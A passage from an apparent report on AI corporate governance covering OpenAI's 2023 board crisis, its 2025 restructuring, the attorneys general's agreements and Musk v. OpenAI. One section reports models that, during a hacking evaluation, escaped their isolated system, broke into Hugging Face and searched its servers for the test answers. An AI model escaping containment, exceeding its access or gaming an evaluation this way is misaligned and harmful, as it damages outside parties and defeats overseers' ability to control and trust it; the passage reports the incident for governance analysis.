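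On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and it also offered to hire OpenAI's staff.

By the end of Monday, between about 91% and 97% of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the directors resigned. Fried and Reiter report 700 signatures, and Field reports more than 750. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

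The board gave way on Wednesday 22 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. He rejoined the board the following March. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, whom it withdrew in 2024 amid scrutiny from competition regulators. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the trial that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety.

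### How far safety was the reason

Most of the evidence that has come out since Sam Altman's removal concerns his honesty. Many early press reports had instead described a struggle between people who feared AI and those who wanted to sell it.

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). When he raised his concerns with the outside directors, they asked for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo in a self-deleting email and did not tell Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

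The outside directors also had complaints. Toner testified that Altman resisted oversight and manipulated the board's processes. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reports that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She said a pattern of behaviour, rather than any one act, led to the dismissal. McCauley told the court that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

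One complaint did concern safety directly. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip this review, and that she did not believe him (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Schizer thought no board should tolerate such conduct, even if the model turned out to be harmless. But Sutskever's memo relied on Murati's word. He had not asked Kwon, whose advice was in question, and he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review.

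Other witnesses disagree about the board's motive. During the crisis Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't want his "hand on agi", which suggests they were thinking about the long-term danger. Yet she testified that her own criticisms of Altman were "completely management related". Shear wrote publicly that week that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner also had a personal quarrel with Altman. In October 2023 she had published a paper that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and he discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board.

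The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a short summary in March 2024 but not the report itself. According to that summary, the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers found that the board had the discretion to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it.

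None of these sources is neutral. WilmerHale worked for directors who wanted to put the dispute behind them, the former directors were defending their own decision, and Sutskever and Murati now run companies that compete with OpenAI. Even so, their accounts are fairly consistent. Nobody has identified a dangerous model that the board was trying to stop. The directors thought they could not rely on what Altman told them, and a board without reliable information from its chief executive cannot judge whether the next model is safe. Safety therefore seems to have been an indirect reason for removing him, but a real one for at least some of the four directors.

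The people at risk learned most of this two and a half years later, because a rival happened to sue OpenAI. They had no right to see the memo or the WilmerHale report, so in 2023 they couldn't tell whether the board was protecting them or making a mistake.

### Power without rights

On paper, only the board could decide who ran OpenAI. The table compares each group's formal power over that decision with its actual influence.

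| Group | Formal power over the decision | Influence in practice |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's directors | Complete | Depended on staff and computers that others could withdraw |
| Employees | None | Could leave together for Microsoft |
| Microsoft | None | Supplied the computers, held licences to the technology and could hire the staff |
| Other investors | None | Could cancel the purchase of employees' shares |
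| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Could sue the directors for neglecting the mission | Took no public part |
| The people at risk | None | None |

Microsoft had influence over OpenAI before the crisis. Much of its investment was in credits for its own data centres, and Altman had told an interviewer earlier in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. During the crisis Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said publicly that his company had the rights it needed to continue the work alone. That made the staff's threat to leave believable. Microsoft was offering them the same work, managers and computers, which made it easier for nearly 800 people to leave together.

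Microsoft's offer also weakened the board's last argument, that letting OpenAI collapse might serve its mission. The technology would have moved with the staff to Microsoft, an ordinary company with a duty to its shareholders, rather than disappearing. The danger would have remained, and the directors would have lost all control over it.

The number of signatures probably overstates how many employees thought the board was wrong. Once most of their colleagues had signed, employees who sided with the directors gained little by refusing, because a company that lost nine-tenths of its staff would have had no work for the rest. Campbell, for example, said in testimony reproduced by SarkariForms that she signed only because she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety.

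The people at risk were what Mitchell and colleagues call a dependent group. They relied on the board to act for them, and the board depended on people who wanted Altman back.

### Whether a better-prepared board could have won

Many observers blame how the directors handled the removal more than OpenAI's governance structure. The directors gave staff one sentence of explanation and never published the examples behind it. According to Quartz (2026), Altman testified that they told him little more. WilmerHale found that they did not warn key partners, conduct a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to respond before dismissing him, and that they did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company.

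Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience. He had also accepted serious allegations second-hand. The memo included a claim that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he did not check it. He now thinks second-hand knowledge is a reason to investigate further.

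Making Murati, the head of technology, interim chief executive may have been the board's most damaging mistake. The board's case rested heavily on her evidence, yet she would not tell the staff so. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati and the chief scientist had explained to employees in person on Friday what they had seen, far fewer people might have signed the letter.

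The directors kept their plan secret because they believed that Altman would outmanoeuvre them if he knew. A long inquiry or a private conversation with Microsoft would have given him time to do so. But this doesn't explain their silence after the dismissal, since they could have prepared a written account of their reasons in advance and released it within the hour.

It is hard to know whether that would have been enough. Murati later claimed that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she had not acted to bring Altman back (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, 2026). Sutskever described his own reversal in testimony as a "Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt (Observer, *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*). Both had wanted the directors to act on Altman's conduct, but within three days of his removal both had concluded that the company could not survive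 it. Better preparation might have kept them on the board's side, but it would not have changed what the staff and investors stood to lose.

### The pull of money and talent

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* focuses on those potential losses. The term "amoral drift" comes from Hart and Zingales's paper on shareholder welfare, where it describes how a listed company loses its good intentions. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for such a company and plans to raise profits by polluting. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan but knows their own shares won't decide the outcome, so each accepts the money and the bid succeeds. Boards that foresee this start polluting first, to keep their share price high and bidders away.

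Nobody could buy control of OpenAI's nonprofit, so that route was closed. The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI came under the same pressure in another way. It could not afford to pay scarce researchers and its computer supplier entirely in cash, so it gave them stakes in its future profits. This created what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", people and companies with a shareholder's interest in profit and the power to cripple the business by leaving. An ordinary shareholder can only sell to someone else, and the company keeps its staff and machines.

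Employees had a lot of money at stake in the share sale that Thrive was preparing in November 2023. An earlier sale had valued OpenAI at $29 billion. Thrive's went ahead after Altman's return and closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion. Ignoring dilution from new shares, a holding worth $1 million at the earlier price was now worth about $2.8 million. During the crisis, buyers were pulling out and some investors considered valuing their OpenAI shares at zero. Employees who had waited years to sell could have lost almost all the value of their shares.

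This account explains the speed and unanimity of the reaction better than the board's clumsiness alone does. Employees at many companies dislike how a board treats a chief executive, but they rarely threaten to leave all at once. The account explains individuals' motives less well. Campbell signed for the sake of safety, Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his shares, and others were loyal to Altman or angry that nobody would explain the decision. The chapter itself describes its version of events as speculation. The account also explains why the board lost but not why it dismissed Altman, since directors who had drifted towards profit would not have done so.

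In May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit, and that governments must regulate AI. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine, defending Altman and citing the WilmerHale review.

If the chapter is right, weakening shareholders' votes does little to protect the people at risk as long as employees and suppliers hold large stakes. A developer could pay staff more in cash and less in shares, or buy computing power from several suppliers so that no single supplier could shut it down. Both would be expensive, and a developer that offered fewer shares might lose its best researchers to a rival.

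### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter draw nearly the opposite lesson. They argue that mission guardians, people with the power to put a company's stated public purpose ahead of its investors' wishes, may do too much as well as too little. The usual criticism, which the Harvard chapter shares, is that guardians will do too little because investors and staff wear them down. But guardians who choose their own successors answer to nobody, and their goal is so open-ended that no one can reward them for reaching it. They may therefore both hurt investors and defeat their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

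By one count, only OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission was sharply at odds with profit. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an 11-member board. Unilever filled two seats, and the other nine directors chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, while the board looked after the social mission and the brand's integrity.

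For two decades, Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. The board says it objected to the closure of a Vermont factory in 2008 and Unilever kept it open. This arrangement broke down in July 2021 over the board's decision to end sales in the occupied West Bank. Israeli law did not allow a company to sell in Israel while refusing customers in the settlements, so the decision threatened all sales in Israel.

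At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, including New York, whose fund held $111 million of its shares. Unilever's market value, about $150 billion before the announcement, quickly fell by almost $10 billion. An activist investor joined its board, and its chief executive announced his retirement. In June 2022 Unilever gave its Israeli distributor permanent rights to the local business, so the sales that the directors had tried to end could continue.

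The directors sued again in 2024 over how Unilever had carried out the December 2022 settlement. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, whose managers imposed a nine-year limit on directors' terms. The limit forced out the chair and two others, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. By early 2026 only the owner's two appointees were left, and the former directors were challenging the changes in court.

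Fried and Reiter find the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors' stakes. They removed Altman partly over safety, but he returned and most of them left. Sutskever and Murati both left in 2024 and founded competing companies. That year OpenAI also closed a team working on how to control very capable AI, as well as Campbell's team, which worked on preparing for it. Fried and Reiter conclude that the company may well have become less safe. They doubt that either crisis would have happened if people with money at risk had appointed the directors.

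Some of the damage in this account is hard to attribute to the guardians. Unilever published disappointing results at about the time of the boycott announcement, and its chief executive's departure also followed a failed attempt to buy a large consumer health business. In the 2022 settlement, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups and agreed to buy ingredients from a Palestinian almond collective. A 2023 amendment set the almond payments at $2 million a year for at least ten years. The directors therefore won something for their cause, although they later accused Unilever of breaking those promises. The paper discloses that Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses.

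OpenAI's investors were at risk of losses for five days, and then their shares rose sharply in value. Harm to the company's mission is more plausible than harm to its investors, but it is uncertain. Sutskever might have left anyway, since he had wanted Altman gone for a year, and nobody knows what Altman would have done under a board that never challenged him.

The two cases also support a different conclusion from Fried and Reiter's. In both, the guardians lost because other people held the practical power. Unilever controlled the ice cream company's managers and operations, and OpenAI's staff and Microsoft controlled what the directors needed to keep OpenAI running. Making the guardians easier for investors to dismiss would not have solved that problem, though it might have discouraged them from starting a fight they could not win.

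Fried and Reiter expect that companies installing guardians in future will give investors a way to remove them, as Anthropic has done with its trust. They argue that this reduces the risk to investors, but accept that it makes guardians more likely to do too little. They do not know whether it is good for society that OpenAI's guardians lack such a check. The check would be bad for the people at risk in a case like the earlier worked example, where shareholders expected to gain from a release that would do far more harm to outsiders. Investors would have most reason to dismiss the directors who refused that release.

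Fried and Reiter are still right that OpenAI's directors answered to too few people. A careless or mistaken board could have destroyed the company without explaining itself to anyone. But guardians could answer to a judge or public official who owns no shares in the company and who could demand their evidence and remove them if they neglected the mission. In November 2023, the attorneys general of Delaware and California came closest to that role.

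## Who could enforce OpenAI's duty to humanity when it restructured?

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California had clear authority to enforce its duty to humanity. Both negotiated conditions instead of going to court. Elon Musk, who had donated to OpenAI in its early years, sued but lost in May 2026 because he had filed too late. A farmer in Bangladesh was among the people OpenAI existed to benefit, but had no part in the negotiations and could not have brought Musk's case.

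### Who can sue a charity

A charity must use its property for its stated purpose. A hospital charity can pay its doctors, but its directors can't divide its savings among themselves or sell the building cheaply to a friend. If a company's directors did this, its shareholders would sue. A charity has no shareholders, and American courts seldom let its beneficiaries, the people it exists to help, sue instead. One reason is that if every patient could challenge a hospital's policies in court, the hospital might spend more on lawyers than on medicine.

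A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, acts for a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's nonprofit answers to two of them because it is a Delaware corporation with its assets in California. An attorney general can demand a charity's records and ask a court to undo a transaction or remove directors. But attorneys general don't have to act, and people who think one is too lenient can do little except complain or vote for someone else. In California, an outsider can also ask the attorney general for permission to sue on the public's behalf.

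Courts make an exception for people with a "special interest" in a charity. In 1990, an appeals court in Washington, DC, let a group of elderly women challenge the planned closure of a charitable home for poor widows. The home served a small, easily identified group, and closing it threatened the whole benefit it provided. Anyone would struggle to show a special interest in OpenAI, because its beneficiaries are all of humanity and everyone has the same interest in its mission.

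Donors are the other main exception. Traditionally, someone who gave money to a charity lost any say over it unless they had reserved a right in the terms of the gift. A foundation had given the University of Bridgeport money to support nursing students, and the university later closed its nursing school. In 1997 Connecticut's highest court refused to let the foundation sue. Some states have since become more willing to let donors enforce the purpose of a gift, and Musk relied on a claim of this kind.

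### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would give up control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own some of the corporation's shares and fund work in health care, education and science. Attorneys general supervise charities, so they would have lost nearly all their authority over the business once the charity stopped controlling it.

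The attorneys general of Delaware and California were already investigating. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had begun a review in October 2024, after news of the plan emerged. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported that Rob Bonta of California had asked how OpenAI intended to move assets out of the charity.

In April 2025, a campaign called Not For Private Gain published an open letter asking both officials to intervene. Its organisers included Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, and lawyers from groups concerned with AI safety. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, also opposed the plan.

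OpenAI reversed course on 5 May 2025 and said the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to pressure from the two attorneys general. But OpenAI still intended to remove the caps on investors' profits, and the campaigners sent a second letter a week later.

That September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this requirement. They were treating a danger to the public as a breach of charity law, which could matter a great deal for catastrophic risk.

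OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The table draws on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit managed it | The nonprofit would be a minority shareholder | The nonprofit appoints the directors and can halt a release |
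| Priority of the mission | Above profit in all decisions | No priority | Above profit in safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit | Almost none | Through the nonprofit and two new agreements |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |

OpenAI had previously excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to its technology, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. The nonprofit can now prevent a sale only where it can block a release on safety grounds.

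The legality of the restructuring is still in dispute. *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, a critical account by the newsletter Obsolete, which followed the negotiations for a year, reports that legal experts thought OpenAI should have had to prove that the change would advance its mission. OpenAI had told Bonta that its nonprofit structure had kept many potential investors away. That is a serious argument if a company needs tens of billions of dollars to keep up with its rivals. But the economist Luigi Zingales replied that a cap on investors' returns of 100 times the original investment hardly limited OpenAI's ability to raise money.

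Later investors had much lower caps on their returns, so OpenAI's complaint is more plausible than he allowed. It is a better explanation of why investors wanted the caps removed than of why the nonprofit should have given up managing the business. No court has decided whether the restructuring advanced the mission, because neither attorney general asked one to.

### What the attorneys general obtained

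The California Attorney General (2025) signed an agreement with OpenAI, and Delaware imposed very similar conditions. Of the agreement's 28 clauses, clause 8 is the most important for the people at risk. It requires the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. OpenAI also had to put this rule in the company's charter, so it binds future directors too.

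Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could reject the extra safety testing in the earlier worked example because of its cost to shareholders, but OpenAI's directors must ignore that cost.

Clause 8 sets no limit on how much danger is acceptable. The mission includes AI's benefits, so directors may still consider the lives an early release could save. A board optimistic about AI could approve a risky release without considering money.

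The charter also doesn't define "safety and security", which Bracy (2026) complains about in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Bracy runs the nonprofit TechEquity and belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition. The rule clearly covers a decision to delay a model after it fails a safety test, but it is less clear whether it covers lobbying against a safety law or promising customers a new model by a certain date.

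Clauses 9 to 11 concern the Safety and Security Committee, a small group of the nonprofit's directors. When OpenAI created the committee in 2024, Sam Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). Morris reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024) that he left that September, when the committee gained the power to delay launches. The agreements keep the committee within the nonprofit and let it halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

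The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, is not allowed to be a director of the for-profit company. He can attend all its board meetings and must receive any safety information its directors receive. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors at the time thought they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. Kolter's access only partly solves that problem, because executives could mislead both boards at once.

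The agreements also protect the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit holds Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The company needs the nonprofit's approval to sell itself, change its mission or give anyone else a vote in choosing directors.

Under clause 19, the nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. But the clause doesn't include a veto, so an attorney general who objected would still have to persuade a court to intervene.

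Clause 19 does not require notice before a release, so OpenAI could release a model that its own staff consider dangerous without warning California, though it must give the state three weeks' notice before moving its headquarters to Texas. Bonta's office meets at least every quarter with senior managers and twice a year with members of a committee of the nonprofit's board. It could learn of the danger at one of these meetings, but OpenAI could easily release the model between them.

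The table applies the five governance rights to the new structure.

| Right | OpenAI Foundation | Attorneys general | Person at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directors | Appoints all the for-profit company's directors | None | None |
| Block decisions | Can halt a release, a sale or a change of mission | Must ask a court | None |
| Get information | Access to the company's research and staff, and to its board meetings through Kolter | Regular meetings and notice of major corporate changes | A public report at least once a year |
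| Sue | As the company's shareholder | To enforce charity law and the agreements | Usually only for their own injury |
| Receive money | About 26% of the shares at the restructuring | Costs of reviewing major changes | None as of right |

The annual report must be public, unlike the statement that Delaware requires of every public benefit corporation. It must describe the company's progress toward its mission, but the agreement doesn't require it to include dangerous test results or the safety committee's decisions.

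The agreement applies only to the attorney general and OpenAI, so nobody else can enforce it directly. Clause 27 lets the two parties end it by mutual written consent. If a future attorney general agreed to drop the safety conditions, the campaigners who fought for them would have no right to object in court.

### Whom the attorneys general represent

Bonta's office signed the agreement "on behalf of the People of the State of California". Several of the agreement's opening paragraphs praise OpenAI for bringing jobs and tax revenue to the state, and the first clause commits the company to keeping its headquarters there. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists that commitment alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets.

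Delaware defines the beneficiaries more broadly. Jennings's office says the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity". The farmer in Bangladesh therefore has a legal representative in Delaware, though not one the farmer chose or can dismiss. California and Delaware together have about 40 million people, or 0.5% of the world's population.

This may make little difference in the worst catastrophes. An attorney general who protects Californians from an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI also protects Bangladeshis. The two groups' interests diverge when harm would fall mainly abroad, or when caution would hurt the local economy. Halting OpenAI's work for a year might be good for humanity but eliminate thousands of jobs in California. Delaware gets a large part of its revenue from registering companies, which gives it a reason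 not to drive them away.

OpenAI appears to have understood this. Obsolete reports that OpenAI executives told *The Wall Street Journal* the company might leave California if it couldn't restructure. Altman later wrote that he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. We can't know how much the possibility of OpenAI leaving influenced Bonta, but no Bangladeshi official had anything comparable at stake on the other side.

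### Whether the nonprofit's control is real

Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, although it still considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's mission. Its organisers particularly valued the rule that the mission comes first on safety matters and the power to stop a release. They regretted that the nonprofit no longer managed the business. But they thought the attorneys general might now supervise OpenAI more closely, because these officials had regular meetings with the company and specific promises they could enforce.

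Robert Weissman of Public Citizen was much more critical. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The directors did try when they dismissed Altman in November 2023, but they failed.

The overlap between the two boards strengthens Weissman's criticism. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the for-profit company's board. The nonprofit's main power is to appoint and remove the company's directors, so nearly everyone who held that power would have been using it on themselves. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) noted that OpenAI did not answer questions about how it would keep the nonprofit independent.

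The agreements required the nonprofit to add, within a year, one more director who would serve only on its board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer without a vote. *Not For Private Gain* had asked for a new director with relevant expertise, and Christiano clearly has it. But nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors, all except him and Kolter, also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an audit by critics of the company a year after the deal.

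Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the overlap between the boards matters less than it seems because the nonprofit's directors owe the mission a duty that the attorneys general can enforce. On safety decisions, people who sit on both boards now have the same duty in each role. The overlap is more worrying for other decisions, where the company's directors may weigh profit against the mission and the nonprofit's directors should check how they do so.

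A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies. Obsolete counted four of the eight directors as plausibly not independent: Altman and three others whose businesses were customers of OpenAI or could benefit from its growth. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that one of the three, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. A director whose wealth depends on OpenAI's continued expansion has a reason to avoid a long pause, though someone who owns shares in a supplier can still make sound decisions about safety.

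The company's charter also lets other shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation, which holds 26% of the votes, opposed a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

Jesse Fried, the Harvard professor who compared OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, thinks the nonprofit's directors have too few constraints. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that they are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. Fried doesn't expect the current directors to do anything drastic, but points out that their successors might. His view is compatible with Weissman's criticism, since the current directors may be reluctant to use the great power they have on paper.

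### Whether anyone has used these powers

The safety committee has delayed models. Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony and reports that Kolter described no pushback from the company.

This is better evidence of the nonprofit's influence than Weissman had in October 2025. Its strength depends on details that are not public, such as how long the delays lasted and what worried the committee. The committee has had the power to delay launches since September 2024, so both requests may have come before the restructuring. The absence of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that its requests never required them to give up much. The committee has not yet halted a valuable model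 in a public dispute with Altman, the staff and investors.

A harder test came in July 2026, when several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated computer system during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had switched off the safety filters for the evaluation. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside world, then searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

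OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the new safeguards at length but does not mention the safety committee. The pause shows that the company will sometimes delay its work for safety, but it is not evidence that the nonprofit forced the delay.

The committee's best-known power is to halt a release, but the models in this incident caused harm before OpenAI had released them. The committee can also review safety practices during development, but that would have helped only if it had known the test was dangerous. Not For Private Gain has urged OpenAI to give the committee full-time staff and outside experts, since a few part-time directors can't follow the work of thousands of employees. *OpenAI Report Card* treats adequate staffing as a requirement of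 the California agreement, but no clause sets a minimum. The nonprofit can demand reasonable resources from the company free of charge, so it would be partly responsible for any shortage of staff.

California's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report the incident. It covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations of this kind. Bonta's authority to supervise charities has no such limits. He opened an investigation and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a report by Politico. By early December, neither Bonta nor Jennings had publicly asked a court to enforce the agreements.

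Attorneys general can also act under consumer protection law, which doesn't depend on OpenAI's nonprofit status. In June 2026, a group of 42 was investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Such cases usually concern harm to a product's users. Charity law could be more useful to people who have never used ChatGPT, because OpenAI's mission covers them too.

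### What a stock market listing would change

According to Grinstein's *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (2026), OpenAI confidentially filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. In September it ruled out a listing that year, and Altman spoke of the risks of AI (The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026)). A later listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. The Class N stock is separate from the Foundation's ordinary shares, so the Foundation could sell its entire financial stake and still appoint every director.

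Selling that stake would make directors easier to dismiss, however. If the Foundation's votes fell from 26% to 10%, dismissing a director would require about 74% of the other votes instead of about 90%. The Foundation may have to choose between selling shares to pay for work on AI risks and keeping them to protect directors who make unpopular safety decisions. Issuing new shares to the public would also reduce the Foundation's percentage.

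A stock market listing would give outsiders more information, because the company would have to publish a prospectus and regular financial reports. It might also let them enforce the mission. OpenAI's charter forbids directors from considering profit in safety decisions, so a charity could buy shares and sue if it found evidence that they had. No court has considered such a claim, and the charity would face the same problems of timing and secrecy as any other shareholder.

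EyesOnOpenAI wants the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that regulates stock markets, to delay a listing or impose conditions on it until OpenAI explains how its structure could affect investors. The coalition argues that investors may not realise that a charity controls the company and must put its mission above the share price. The agency's job is to protect investors, but disclosure could also help the people at risk from AI. If a prospectus warned that the Foundation might halt a profitable model, investors would find it harder to complain if it did.

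Fried warns that if OpenAI's structure keeps investors from paying a good price for the company, it may ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. Both are elected and could be replaced, so OpenAI might have to persuade people who had no part in negotiating it. The people at risk would again depend on two state officials to refuse.

### What Musk v. OpenAI decided

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and donated about $38 million in its first years. He sued in 2024, arguing that he had given the money to a charity that would develop AI safely for humanity, and that Altman and Greg Brockman had turned it into a business that enriched them. The main claims at trial were breach of charitable trust, meaning the misuse of property dedicated to a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

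Musk asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. If he had won all of this, he would have achieved far more than the attorneys general did. He owned xAI, a competing AI developer, and could have profited from the damage to OpenAI.

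Musk's standing depended on his donation. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring before a trial but offered to hold one quickly. Obsolete reports that she made clear she would have the power to block it if Musk had standing. She later let the charitable trust claim go to trial, so she evidently did not think that only an attorney general could bring it.

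Neither attorney general joined the case. Jennings told the court in December 2024 that she was conducting her own review. In 2025, Bonta's office declined Musk's request to take part, saying it did not see how his lawsuit served the public interest. California's agreement with OpenAI did not affect the case, because under clause 23 the agreement's terms do not determine anyone's rights in other litigation.

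On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal. The jury found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026)).

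Because the claims were late, the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, it also didn't need to consider whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos, and he told the Daily Journal that the evidence of a breach was strong.

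Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested the appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's finding about what someone knew and when.

The case shows that a large donor can get a charitable trust claim against an AI developer to trial. A trial can force a company to reveal information. Kolter's account of the delayed models, for example, became public only because Musk sued. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't settle how specific a donor's conditions must be or what a court could order if the donor won.

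It also shows how easily time limits can defeat a claim about a gradual change. OpenAI changed in stages between 2019 and 2025. A donor who sues early may be unable to prove harm, and may miss the deadline by waiting until the harm is obvious. Another donor could argue that the 2025 restructuring was a new breach with its own three-year limit, which would run until October 2028. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring many charity cases, so Bonta or a successor could act on some conduct after a donor's time had run out. The agreement allows this if OpenAI's information proves false or incomplete.

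Few people at risk could use the donor exception, even if they acted in time. OpenAI now raises its money from investors and customers, and a newer developer may never have had a donor. The farmer would instead have to show a special interest in OpenAI's mission. A court that accepted the risk of death as a special interest would have to explain why the other eight billion people could not sue on the same ground.

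## Whom does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust answer to?

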